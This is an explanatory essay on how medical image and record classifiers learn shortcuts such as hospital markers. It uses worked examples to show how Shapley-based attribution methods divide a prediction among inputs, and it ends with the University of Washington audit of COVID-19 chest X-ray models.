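# Shapley-based explanations and the discovery of shortcuts in medical prediction models

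## How a medical model comes to rely on a shortcut

Medical prediction models are computer programs that estimate, from an X-ray, a scan or a patient's record, how likely the patient is to have or develop a condition. Researchers usually build them by machine learning. They give a program thousands of past cases with the right answers, and the program adjusts itself until its outputs match those answers. Some of these models score very well by using cues that have nothing to do with disease, such as the lettering that one hospital prints on its films. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but is not a sign of the condition.

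One way to look for shortcuts is to compute an explanation of the model's output. Shapley-based methods, the best known of which is the software package SHAP, use a game theory rule for dividing a joint payoff to divide a model's output among its inputs, so that each patch of an image or entry in a record gets a score. Researchers have credited these scores with revealing several shortcuts in medical models. How much credit the scores deserve depends on what the shortcut was and what other checks would have caught it, so this section first explains how a model comes to use a shortcut.

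### What training rewards

A pneumonia classifier sorts chest films into those that show the disease and those that do not. Each training film has a label, 1 for pneumonia and 0 for none. For every film, the model computes the log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of pneumonia. Log odds of 4 mean odds of e⁴, or about 55 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.98. Explanations often use this scale because contributions to the log odds can be added together, whereas probabilities cannot exceed 1.

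Training adjusts the model's weights to lower a penalty (the "loss") averaged over all the films. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which for a single film is −ln of the probability the model gave to the correct label. It is 0.02 if that probability was 0.98, 0.69 if it was 0.5, and 3.9 if it was 0.02. The loss depends only on this probability, not on whether the model used the lungs to reach it. If a shadow in the lung and a letter in the corner separate the labels equally well, they give the same loss, and training to lower it does not favor the shadow.

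Training may well favor an easy cue, such as a letter on the film. The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to the log odds is p − y, where p is the predicted probability and y is the label. The correction at each step is therefore 0.5 in size while the model is undecided about a film, and only 0.02 once it gives the right answer with 98% confidence. Once an easy cue produces confident right answers, training does very little to make the model learn anything harder. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which gave the phenomenon its current name, also argues that cross-entropy encourages networks to stop learning once they have a simple predictor. It adds that larger data sets rarely remove the opportunity for shortcuts.

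### Two hospitals and a third

In an invented example, hospital A supplies 1,000 chest X-rays, all from patients with pneumonia, and hospital B supplies 1,000, all from healthy people. Technicians stamp a small "A" or "B" in the corner of every film to show which hospital it came from. A developer shuffles the films together, trains a model on 1,600 of them and holds back 400 for testing. A genuine lung shadow appears in 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy people, both at these hospitals and everywhere else.

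The model could learn either of two rules. The stamp rule gives log odds of 4 to a film with an "A" and −4 to a film with a "B". The shadow rule gives log odds of about 2.1 to a film with a shadow and −1.5 to a film without one, which are the best values the data allow.

Developers in medicine nearly always compare such rules by their AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with a tie counting as half. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Under the shadow rule, the sick patient scores higher in 72% of pairs (0.8 × 0.9) and ties in 26%, so the AUC is 0.85. Under the stamp rule, the sick patient always scores higher, so the AUC is 1.

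A third hospital, C, tries the model. Hospital C treats both sick and healthy patients and stamps a "C" on every film. Because the stamp is always the same, the stamp rule gives every film the same score and ranks the films no better than chance.

| Rule | Average loss, films from A and B | AUC, held-out films from A and B | AUC, hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stamp in the corner | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
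| Shadow in the lung | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Training will go for the stamp, and a developer who looks only at the held-out films will be delighted with the result. The 400 films were new to the model, but they came from A and B, where the letter predicts the label just as well as it did in training. A test of this sort, on unseen cases from the hospitals that supplied the training data, is an internal test. An external test uses cases from hospitals that supplied none. The drop from internal to external performance is the generalisation gap, here 0.50 for the stamp rule and zero for the shadow rule. (Regulatory documents use a different vocabulary. In draft guidance of January 2025 the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, files what developers call internal testing under "development" and keeps "validation" for evidence that a device meets the requirements of its intended use.)

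The problem comes from how the developer assembled the data. Positive and negative cases come from different places, so any difference between the places predicts the label. This is called confounding by source. Cropping out the stamps would not fix it, because the two hospitals will also differ in their scanners, exposure settings, patient ages and file compression. Another 10,000 films from each hospital would not help either, because the pool would still contain no healthy patients from A and no sick patients from B, and a model needs those films to distinguish "has pneumonia" from "came from A". DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, describe this arrangement as near worst-case confounding and found it in the data behind several published COVID-19 detectors.

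### Hospital identity in real films

Real data are seldom as bad as the invented case, but a milder version still does harm. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions. At Mount Sinai Hospital, 34.2% of the X-rays were labeled as pneumonia, against 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in an Indiana network. The difference was so large that a rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH X-ray reached an AUC of 0.861 on the two sets combined.

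A neural network that the team trained on both sets did better still, with an internal AUC of 0.931. When the team scored it on each training hospital separately, however, it reached 0.805 on Mount Sinai films and 0.733 on NIH films, about the same as networks trained at a single hospital achieved on their own films (0.802 and 0.750). Recognizing the hospital doesn't help when all the films come from the same one, so the jump to 0.931 came largely from telling the two hospitals apart, and the network had not become much better at reading lungs. It did not seem to have become worse either, since its AUC on Indiana films was 0.815, compared with 0.725 and 0.756 for the single-hospital networks, though Indiana had only 39 positive films and the uncertainty is wide.

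Zech and colleagues then varied the confounding deliberately. They drew cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the internal AUC was 0.739 and the Indiana AUC was 0.732. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the internal AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641. This is better evidence of a shortcut than the AUC gap in the natural data, because only the link between hospital and disease had changed.

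A separate network identified the source hospital of more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai films. Part of the signal came from the metal token that technicians place at the edge of the film to mark left or right, but on a sample of NIH films, nearly three quarters of the image regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. A similar shortcut was available within a single hospital. A network could distinguish Mount Sinai's portable films taken in the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and the two groups had different rates of pneumonia (41.1% and 32.8%).

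Still, a network's ability to recognise the hospital does not show that a disease model uses that information. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) distinguishes a spurious correlation, which may exist in the data without the predictor using it, from a shortcut, which the predictor has learned to rely on. The survey cites an experiment in which Zhang (2026) removed hospital information from the features that UNI, a large pathology model, computes from tissue images. The AUC for recognising the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961, so the diagnosis hardly needed the hospital information.

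A generalisation gap is also imperfect evidence of a shortcut, because it can appear when images from another machine merely look different from the training images. Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, cite a study of prostate MRI from 13 European centres in which the AUC fell by 0.05 on average when a model was given scans from another manufacturer or protocol. A shortcut can also leave no gap. Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as rules that fail on different data, which fits the stamp but is too narrow for medicine. Zech and colleagues point out that a cue rooted in common medical practice may carry over from hospital to hospital and still make the model useless to a doctor. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise patient sex and the direction of the X-ray beam equally well at old and new hospitals,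 so even part of an external score may come from shortcuts.

### Four kinds of shortcut

What an investigator can do about a shortcut depends on what it looks like, and by that measure shortcuts fall into four kinds.

The easiest shortcuts to deal with are small visible objects, such as markers, tubes, pacemakers and ink on the skin. They have a definite place and outline, so someone who sees one highlighted can recognise it, cover it and test the model again. A standard example is the chest drain. Public sets of chest films often include patients already treated for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and, as *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) explains, the drain is visible, so a network can learn to find the drain instead of the disease. This harms patients in the emergency department who have a collapsed lung but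 no drain yet.

Signals such as scanner noise, blur and exposure have no outline and are spread across the image, so covering one region does little to remove them. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, studied photoacoustic imaging, which sends laser pulses into tissue and records the resulting ultrasound. Even after the team corrected the visible artefacts, a network could tell machines of the same make and model apart with an AUC of 1.0, or 0.98 from patches of 3 by 3 millimetres, about 1% of the image. The team also trained classifiers for arterial disease on data in which the machine used was correlated with the diagnosis, and the classifiers' performance dropped sharply when that correlation weakened or reversed. The device fingerprints were real, but the team set the strength of the correlation.

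Patient traits include sex and age. Projection, the direction in which the beam crosses the chest, can be grouped with them because it often differs for patients who are too ill to stand. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, cite their earlier finding that Alzheimer's classifiers for brain MRI exploited sex and race, which networks can detect from such scans but clinicians generally cannot. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, treat sex as a confounder in detecting pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, on chest films. Because these traits exist at every hospital, external testing may not reveal that a model relies on them. They also show up in ordinary anatomy, so a highlighted heart might indicate heart disease or only that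 the patient is a man.

A model can also rely on record entries that reflect care already given. A doctor who suspects that a patient is deteriorating orders more tests and closer monitoring, and the record stores both. As an illustration, *Toward universal representations of the living* sketches an early-warning system that scores well at its home hospital by exploiting laboratory ordering and monitoring frequency. The mechanism requires nothing unusual. In extreme cases, the entry records the outcome itself or a reaction to it, which researchers call label leakage. These cues are named columns in a table, so they are easier to identify than a blurred patch of colour in an image, but interpreting them still requires knowing why the hospital made the entry.

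These categories are rough (a drain is also a trace of treatment), but they affect what an explanation can do. *Mask of Truth*, which tested networks on partly masked medical images, found strong signs of shortcut use in chest X-rays but none in the performance figures for glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve. Even if its explanation maps for the eye photographs highlighted the right region, the model could still be using the wrong feature within it.

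In the invented example, an attribution map would put a bright patch over the letter "A". But covering that corner and retesting the model would also expose the rule, as would a trial at hospital C or ten minutes spent looking at films from both hospitals. At Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues learned from manual review of the images why a network could tell the departments apart: the emergency department's machines came from another manufacturer, and the archive stored their films with black and white reversed. When researchers report that a Shapley-based explanation revealed a shortcut, it matters whether the explanation gave them the first hint of a cue nobody had thought of, or illustrated one they could have found, or had already found, by other means.

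## How Shapley values divide a prediction among pixels or patient variables

SHAP uses a rule that the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the payoff of a cooperative game among its players according to what each contributed. SHAP treats the model's output as the payoff and the model's inputs as the players.

### A marker and an opacity

Suppose a pneumonia classifier responds to two things on a chest X-ray, a text marker in the corner and an opacity, which is a pale patch in the lung that may be a sign of infection. The classifier's output, in log odds, is 0 for an X-ray with neither, 6 with only the marker, 2 with only the opacity, and 10 with both. A developer wants to know how much of the 10 came from the marker.

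The marker's effect depends on what else is on the film. It adds 6 to the prediction for an empty film and 8 for a film that already has the opacity. An input's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the prediction when the inputs are added one at a time, in every possible order.

| Order | Marker adds | Opacity adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker first, then opacity | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Opacity first, then marker | 8 | 2 | 10 |
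| Average (the Shapley value) | 7 | 3 | 10 |

Removing one input at a time from the full film gives different numbers. Without the marker, the output falls from 10 to 2, a loss of 8. Without the opacity, it falls from 10 to 6, a loss of 4. These losses add up to 12, more than the 10 there was to divide. Together, the marker and the opacity raise the output by 2 more than the sum of their separate effects (10 against 6 + 2), and removal counts this bonus twice, once for each input. Shapley values give half of the bonus to each.

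With n inputs there are n! possible orders, but many of them place the same set of inputs ahead of input i, so the average simplifies to a sum over sets:

φᵢ = Σ over all sets S without i of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the Shapley value of input i, v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are present, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The last bracket is the change in output when input i is added to S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i, because there are |S|! ways to arrange those inputs and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange the ones that come after i. With two inputs, both fractions are one half, as in the table.

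Other rules could also divide 10 between two inputs. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), the paper that introduced SHAP, makes the case for Shapley values. Building on older results in game theory, it shows that among explanations that give each input one score and add the scores up, only Shapley values have three properties. Local accuracy means that the scores, plus a base value, sum to the model's output. Missingness means that an absent input gets zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before in every combination, that input's score does not fall.

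*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, however, that the theorem leaves the choice of the function v open and that this choice matters. The invented example specified all four outputs, but for a real model, someone has to decide what it means to run it without the marker.

### What "absent" means

A network built for images of 512 by 512 pixels cannot run on an image with some pixels missing. The usual solution is to keep the one trained model and fill in each missing input with values from other cases, called the background data. The value v(S) is then the model's average output when the inputs in S come from the case under study and the rest come from the background data. The alternative is to train a separate model for every combination of inputs, which requires 2ⁿ models for n inputs (more than a million for 20 inputs).

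The choice of background changes what the scores measure. The stamp rule from the two invented hospitals, for example, gives 4 to an "A" and −4 to a "B". A developer who explains one film from hospital A could get any of these answers:

| Background films | Average output for the background | Score of the stamp |
|---|---|---|
| All from hospital B | −4 | 8 |
| Half from each hospital | 0 | 4 |
| All from hospital A | 4 | 0 |

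All three scores are correct. Each is the stamp's share of the difference between this film's output and the average output for the background. In the last row, the stamp gets zero even though it alone determines the output, because swapping one "A" for another leaves the output unchanged. An investigator who compared sick patients only with other sick patients from the same hospital would miss this shortcut.

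The middle row is also the average of the other two, as it would be in general. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that, when substitutes come from the background regardless of the inputs that are present, the scores equal the average of the scores computed against each background case separately. Comparing against a single film made by averaging the background films can give different scores unless the model is linear.

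Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) more strictly, as a conditional expectation, the average output over cases that share the known values in S. If a patient is known to be 80, the substitutes for the other entries should come from people of about 80. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the distribution this requires is typically unknown and must be approximated. Lundberg and Lee's simplest approximation assumes that the inputs are independent, which leads back to drawing substitutes regardless of the known values. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists a third option, which fills in the absent inputs according to the causal structure of the data. It calls this the interventional baseline, whereas *Explaining a Series of Models* uses "interventional" for substitutes drawn regardless of the other inputs.

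### Masking image regions: SHAP and LIME

An image of 512 by 512 pixels has 262,144 inputs, and covering one of them would rarely change the prediction. SHAP for images therefore usually divides the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels, and hides many different combinations of them by covering, blurring or filling them in. It runs the model on each altered image and uses the outputs to calculate how much each patch contributed. *Mask of Truth* used this method on its chest X-rays and eye photographs, with a covering mask and a limit of 1,000 evaluations. Fifty patches would have about 10¹⁵ combinations, so 1,000 evaluations are a small sample, and the scores are estimates that can vary slightly between runs.

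LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which appeared a year before SHAP, also hides patches and watches the output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed approximating a complicated model near one case by a simple one. For an image, LIME greys out random combinations of superpixels, records the model's output for each altered image, and fits a linear equation to the results:

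g = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φ_M z_M

Each z is 1 if its patch is visible and 0 if it is grey, and the coefficient φ is the patch's score. The fit gives more weight to altered images that resemble the original and keeps only a limited number of patches so that a person can read the result.

Lundberg and Lee observed that LIME, SHAP and several other methods all produce explanations in the form of this equation. What separates LIME from SHAP is how the fit weights the altered images. Ribeiro and colleagues chose LIME's weights by judgment, as a function that falls with distance from the original. Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights would make the fitted coefficients equal the Shapley values. An image with k of its M patches visible must get the weight

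(M − 1) / [ C(M, k) × k × (M − k) ]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k patches out of M. The weight is infinite when all the patches are visible or none are, which forces the equation to match the model exactly at those two points. Otherwise it is largest when almost everything or almost nothing is visible. The method that uses these weights is Kernel SHAP.

The marker and opacity example shows how Kernel SHAP and LIME can differ. Under Kernel SHAP, the two scores must sum to 10, and the films with only the marker (output 6) and only the opacity (output 2) have equal weight. The scores closest to 6 and 2 that sum to 10 are 7 and 3. Now suppose that a LIME-style fit gives the full film a weight of 1, a film with one part hidden 0.5, and a film with both hidden 0.2. The best fit gives the marker 7.4, the opacity 3.4 and the base value −1. These sum to 9.8 rather than the model's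 output of 10, so local accuracy fails. The marker still scores well above the opacity, and an investigator looking for a suspicious cue might not care about the difference. Lundberg and Lee's unification showed that LIME and SHAP fit the same kind of equation, though their scores can differ, and that only one set of weights gives the equation the three properties.

LIME's fit also depends on which altered images the program draws, which is one of several reasons to treat a single run with caution. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook the uncertainty in how LIME fits its explanation.

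### Expected Gradients

Expected Gradients scores each pixel using the network's gradients, which is much faster than masking pixels one by one. The gradient for a pixel is the rate at which the output changes when that pixel gets slightly brighter. The gradient at the film itself can be misleading because the outputs of some parts of a network stop changing once their input is large enough. The gradient through those parts is then zero, even if the pixel was essential to making that input large.

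*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced Integrated Gradients, which gradually blends a reference image x′ into the film x and averages the gradient at each pixel along the way. Each pixel's score is its average gradient multiplied by the difference between the film and the reference at that pixel. The scores sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the film and for the reference.

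Researchers often chose a completely black image as the reference. That choice has an awkward consequence, because a pixel that is black in the film has not changed, so its difference from the reference is zero and so is its score. On an X-ray, a dark border could drive the prediction and still be blank on the heat map. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, proposed averaging over many references drawn from a data set:

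φᵢ(x) = average over x′ and α of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ

The program draws a random background image x′ as the reference and a random number α between 0 and 1. It blends the film with x′ in proportions set by α, computes the gradient, multiplies it by the difference between the two images, and repeats. Erion and colleagues used 100 samples for their example maps. As the number of draws grows, the sum of the scores approaches the model's output for the film minus its average output over the background images. Integrated Gradients is the special case with one reference.

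Erion and colleagues designed Expected Gradients mainly to improve training, by penalising networks whose attributions were implausible. They also compared it with Integrated Gradients on 18 benchmarks that keep or hide the inputs with the highest or lowest scores and measure the effect on the model. It did better on 17, but usually by small margins (3.73 against 3.67 on one). The data were also synthetic, so the benchmarks are a poor guide to how much better Expected Gradients heat maps would be on chest films.

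Integrated Gradients is connected to Shapley values through a later version of Shapley's theory, which he developed with Robert Aumann for games with infinitely many players who each contribute a negligible amount. Because such players can't be added in every possible order, the Aumann-Shapley rule increases everyone's participation together, from none to full, and credits each player with what it adds along the way. According to *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019), Integrated Gradients computes this credit. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) describes the method as taken from the Aumann-Shapley cost-sharing rule.

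Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can disagree. Suppose the model's output is 6m + 2o + 2mo, where m and o run from 0 to 1 as the marker and the opacity fade in. This gives the same four outputs as the original example. When both fade in together, with m = o = α, the gradient for the marker is 6 + 2α, which averages 7, and the gradient for the opacity is 2 + 2α, which averages 3. These averages equal the Shapley values. If the last term were 2m²o, the four outputs would be the same, but the averages would be 7.33 and 2.67. Integrated Gradients scores depend on the model's outputs for partly faded films, while Shapley values computed by switching inputs on and off do not. An Expected Gradients map and a superpixel SHAP map of the same film can therefore differ without either being wrong.

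DeGrave and colleagues used Expected Gradients for their COVID-19 audit, with the COVID-negative training images as background. Since the positive and negative films came from different sources, this resembles the first row of the stamp table, where a cue that marks the source gets its full score. They also tried a background from the external data set for several radiographs and got similar maps, which is somewhat reassuring. They preferred such methods partly because the methods are proven to attribute importance to important pixels and not to unimportant ones. This holds only relative to the background, since a stamp identical to every stamp in the background gets a score of zero however much the model depends on it.

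### TreeExplainer and patient records

For patient records stored as tables, developers often prefer ensembles of decision trees to neural networks. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the patient is over 60, and each path through the tests ends at a leaf, which gives the output. An ensemble adds up the outputs of hundreds or thousands of trees. These models change in steps, so their gradients are not useful for explaining them. Masking methods are slow when a table has hundreds of columns. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) introduced TreeExplainer, which uses the structure of the trees to compute Shapley values without sampling.

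A hypothetical decision tree, trained on 1,000 patients, estimates the log odds of kidney failure. It first splits the patients by age and gives the 500 who are 60 or younger an output of −2. It then splits the 500 who are over 60 by whether they have high creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys filter out of the blood. The 100 with high creatinine get 3, and the other 400 get −1. A 70-year-old with high creatinine therefore gets 3.

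When a tree splits on an absent variable, TreeExplainer follows both branches and averages the results, weighting each branch by the share of training patients who took it. In this example, the tree splits first on age, and half of the training patients get an output of −2. The other half are split on creatinine, with 20% of them getting an output of 3 and 80% getting −1. With both variables absent, the output is 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × (−1)) = −1.1. For a patient whose output is 3, it is −0.2 with only age known and 0.5 with only creatinine known. Age adds 0.9 when it comes first and 2.5 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 1.7. Creatinine adds 1.6 when it comes first and 3.2 when it comes second, so its value is 2.4. The two values sum to 4.1, the difference between the base value of −1.1 and the patient's output of 3.

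An older method, which Lundberg and colleagues call the Saabas method, also credits each variable with the change in expected output when the tree splits on it, but it considers only the order in which the tree makes its splits. It would give age 0.9 and creatinine 3.2. Their paper shows that this method underrates variables near the top of a tree, which are probably the most important because the training procedure chose them first. A model can sometimes change to depend more on a variable while that variable's Saabas value falls.

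A naive exact calculation evaluates every subset of the variables, and each added variable doubles the number of subsets. TreeExplainer instead passes through each tree once, tracking what proportion of the subsets would reach each leaf. Its running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that sampling-based methods would have needed almost two days of processor time to produce reasonably stable scores for one of the paper's three medical data sets, which had 333 variables on patients with chronic kidney disease.

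Fast computation helps developers find shortcuts because they can explain the predictions for every patient in a data set instead of a few. Lundberg and colleagues plot each variable's scores for all patients as a row of dots, so a variable that strongly affects the predictions for a few patients remains visible, whereas an average would hide it. They also compute interaction values, which separate a variable's own effect from its joint effects with others. For the marker and the opacity, the individual effects would be 6 and 2, with the joint bonus of 2 listed separately. A variant of TreeExplainer compares each patient with individual background patients (the paper used 200). It can explain a model's error as well as its output, and the team used these error explanations to monitor a model on hospital data.

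"Exact" here means free of sampling error. In the example, the averaging rule gave equal weight to patients over and under 60 when only creatinine was known, although people with high creatinine are probably older. The rule therefore only approximates the conditional expectation in the definition of SHAP.

### Limits that follow from the definition

All of these methods run the model on cases that do not exist. No patient has a grey square over one lung, and a blend of two patients' X-rays may show four collarbones. If the output changes, the cause may be the missing region or the unnatural appearance of the image. *Mask of Truth* illustrates how much a mask can matter with a glaucoma classifier trained on eye photographs in which everything was blacked out except the optic disc, the spot where the nerve leaves the eye. When the visible window was slightly enlarged for only one diagnostic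 group, the AUC rose to 1.0 because the size of the window had become a cue.

Substitutes that fit the rest of the case avoid the strangest images, but they spread credit among correlated inputs. Suppose that hospital A's films are also darker than hospital B's, and that the model still uses only the stamp. If half the background comes from each hospital and substitutes are drawn regardless of the rest of the case, the stamp gets 4 points and the exposure gets 0. With conditional substitutes, a dark film must come from A and carry an "A" stamp, so the exposure determines the stamp. Whichever comes first gets all 4 points, so each averages 2, even though the model never uses the exposure.

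The first answer is more useful for an audit because it identifies the input that the model depends on. To get it, however, the program has to test bright films with an "A" and dark films with a "B", which were both absent from the training set. Lundberg and colleagues describe the same trade-off in their benchmarks, where filling in hidden values realistically encourages methods to assign importance to correlated variables. Neither kind of substitute helps much when two cues are redundant, because they may share the credit even though the model needs only one of them.

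Another limitation of superpixel methods is that they assign credit only to regions of an image, so they cannot express a cue that belongs to the image as a whole. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro" because of their overall colour. Scanner noise and exposure are cues of the same kind. If a model relies on them, its heat map may show faint patches all over the film, which an investigator could easily dismiss as a messy explanation of a sound model.

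Finally, a Shapley value describes the model, not the disease. The marker's 7 means that the output depends heavily on the marker, and it would be 7 whether the marker caused pneumonia, merely accompanied it, or had nothing to do with it outside the training data. This is useful to an auditor looking for shortcuts, since relying on a shortcut is a fact about the model. But when a result seems medically sensible, it is easy to mistake it for a fact about patients. In their kidney model, Lundberg and colleagues found that a high white blood cell count raised the predicted risk more when blood urea nitrogen, a waste product, was also high. They wrote that this supports the notion that inflammation may contribute to faster kidney decline. They may be right, but the scores would look the same if patients whose kidneys were already failing caught more infections.

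## The University of Washington audit of COVID-19 chest X-ray classifiers

In 2020 many research groups trained networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays, and several reported nearly perfect scores. The groups hoped the networks would help hospitals short of laboratory tests and catch infections that tests had missed. Alex DeGrave and Joseph Janizek, two medical students also pursuing doctorates in computer science at the University of Washington, suspected that the networks had learned to recognise something other than the disease. They ran an audit with their supervisor, Su-In Lee, posted it as a preprint in September 2020, and published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021.

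Janizek and Lee, who had helped Erion and colleagues develop Expected Gradients, applied it to the COVID-19 classifiers. They also tested the classifiers on X-rays from other hospitals, trained a second kind of network to redraw the X-rays, and edited some X-rays by hand. Because they used all these methods on the same classifiers, the study gives a fair idea of what the heat maps contributed and what required other methods.

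### Rebuilding the models

The team audited networks it had trained itself, not the published classifiers. As DeGrave explained in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, researchers had released instructions for making their models instead of the trained models. Training involves chance, so the same instructions can produce many different models. The team therefore designed a representative model and varied it to produce hundreds of networks. The findings apply to a common method and are good evidence about any model made with it. But the team did not compute a heat map for COVID-Net, an open-source classifier whose training data it set out to imitate.

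The main network was a DenseNet-121, a 121-layer convolutional network that some of the published work had also used. The team started from weights learned on ImageNet, a large database of ordinary photographs, and gave the network 15 outputs, one for COVID-19 and 14 for other chest findings. They trained it for 30 passes through the data and kept the version with the best AUC on films set aside for that purpose. They repeated this five times with different random splits, keeping each patient's films together so that no patient appeared in both training and testing.

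They assembled two data sets, each from one repository of COVID-negative films and one repository that supplied the positives.

| | Dataset I, negatives (ChestX-ray14) | Dataset I, positives (GitHub-COVID) | Dataset II, negatives (PadChest) | Dataset II, positives (BIMCV-COVID-19+) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 112,120 | 408 | 96,270 | 1,596 |
| Patients | 30,805 | 262 | 63,939 | 1,015 |
| Mean age | 46.9 | 57.0 | 65.5 | 61.2 |
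| Women | 43.5% | 35.8% | 50.9% | 43.2% |
| Films taken from the front (AP) | 40.0% | 26.0% | 4.7% | 58.1% |

Dataset I combines images from two sources, following the published method. ChestX-ray14 comes from a single American hospital, the NIH Clinical Center, while GitHub-COVID collects images from scientific articles and websites around the world. The main text of the preprint describes all 408 GitHub-COVID films as positive, but DeGrave and colleagues count only 312 as positive in the supplement, and most of the others show pneumonia from other causes. These 96 films are the only negatives in Dataset I from the same source as the positives, while more than 112,000 negatives come from ChestX-ray14. That is far too few to stop a network from using an image's source to predict COVID-19.

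Dataset II was meant to be better. Both of its repositories come from the region of Valencia in Spain, and the same research team published them. But PadChest covers one hospital and BIMCV-COVID-19+ several, and they date from different periods. The last row of the table shows how much these differences could matter. In an AP (anterior-posterior) film the beam enters through the chest, and in the more usual PA film it enters through the back. Even after films of patients lying down had been removed, 58% of the films in the positive repository were AP, against 5% in the negative one.

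### Testing at other hospitals

The team tested each network on held-out films from its own data set and on films from the other one. The October 2020 preprint gives these averages over the five runs:

| Trained on | Internal AUC | External AUC | Internal AUC above chance | External AUC above chance | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 0.992 | 0.76 | 0.492 | 0.26 | 47% |
| Dataset II | 0.995 | 0.70 | 0.495 | 0.20 | 60% |

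DeGrave and colleagues wrote that half of the predictive performance was lost. As the last three columns show, "half" refers only to the part of the AUC above 0.5, the score for guessing. The AUC itself fell by 23% and 30%. The news page of the university's computer science department, the Allen School (2021), reported that accuracy fell by half, which is not what the team measured.

These estimates are rough. The external AUCs varied between runs, with standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.05, which moves the share lost by eight to ten percentage points. The internal score for Dataset I also rests on few cases, because the team set aside a tenth of the GitHub-COVID films for testing, which left about 30 positive films in each run's internal test. Still, a gap this large would remain even with considerable noise, and it appeared in both directions.

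A fall in performance can have causes other than shortcuts, and the team tested several. One possibility was that the network was too complex and memorised quirks that a simpler one would ignore. To test this, they trained AlexNet, an older and simpler network, and a logistic regression on features from a network trained only on ordinary photographs. Neither did better than the DenseNet on the other data set, with external AUCs from 0.49 to 0.70. One had a smaller gap between internal and external AUC, but only because its internal AUC was just 0.75. A DenseNet with a single output for COVID-19, instead of 15 outputs, had external AUCs of 0.74 and 0.62.

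Another possible explanation is that "positive" meant different things in the two data sets. Authors tend to publish X-rays on which the disease is visible, whereas the BIMCV labels came from laboratory tests, and a patient can test positive with clear lungs. A network that had learned genuine signs of COVID-19 from the articles would then miss many of the Spanish cases. The team tested this by relabelling the BIMCV films, counting a film as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of the disease. Networks trained on Dataset II with the new labels had an AUC of 0.973 internally and 0.74 externally, which narrowed the gap from about 0.30 to 0.23. The standard deviation of the external AUC was 0.05 with the old labels and 0.07 with the new ones, so this small improvement may be due to chance.

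The team concluded that reliance on spurious correlations was the best remaining explanation. That seems right, but the external test alone isn't enough to show it, because unfamiliar machines can also lower a score. Dataset II also isn't a clean test like hospital C in the invented example, because its positives and negatives again came from different places. A network trained on Dataset I might use cues that happen to separate the Spanish repositories correctly or the wrong way round, and the external AUC would combine both effects.

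The confounding also rules out unsupervised domain adaptation, a popular remedy in which a developer trains the network so that its internal features no longer indicate which source an X-ray came from. When every positive comes from one source and every negative from another, a feature that indicates the disease also indicates the source, so the training would remove both signals. Janizek told the Allen School that such techniques can help when the association is weaker but fail when it is perfect.

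### What the heat maps highlighted

At this point the team knew that something was wrong with the classifiers but not which cues they used, so it computed heat maps. The main text calls these saliency maps, and the methods section identifies the technique as Expected Gradients, with the COVID-negative training X-rays as background. Expected Gradients belongs to the Shapley family through the Aumann-Shapley rule. The SHAP documentation lists it among the package's explainers and describes it as an adaptation of Integrated Gradients that approximates SHAP values. The team did not switch image regions on and off in every order, so the audit is "Shapley-based" only in this extended sense.

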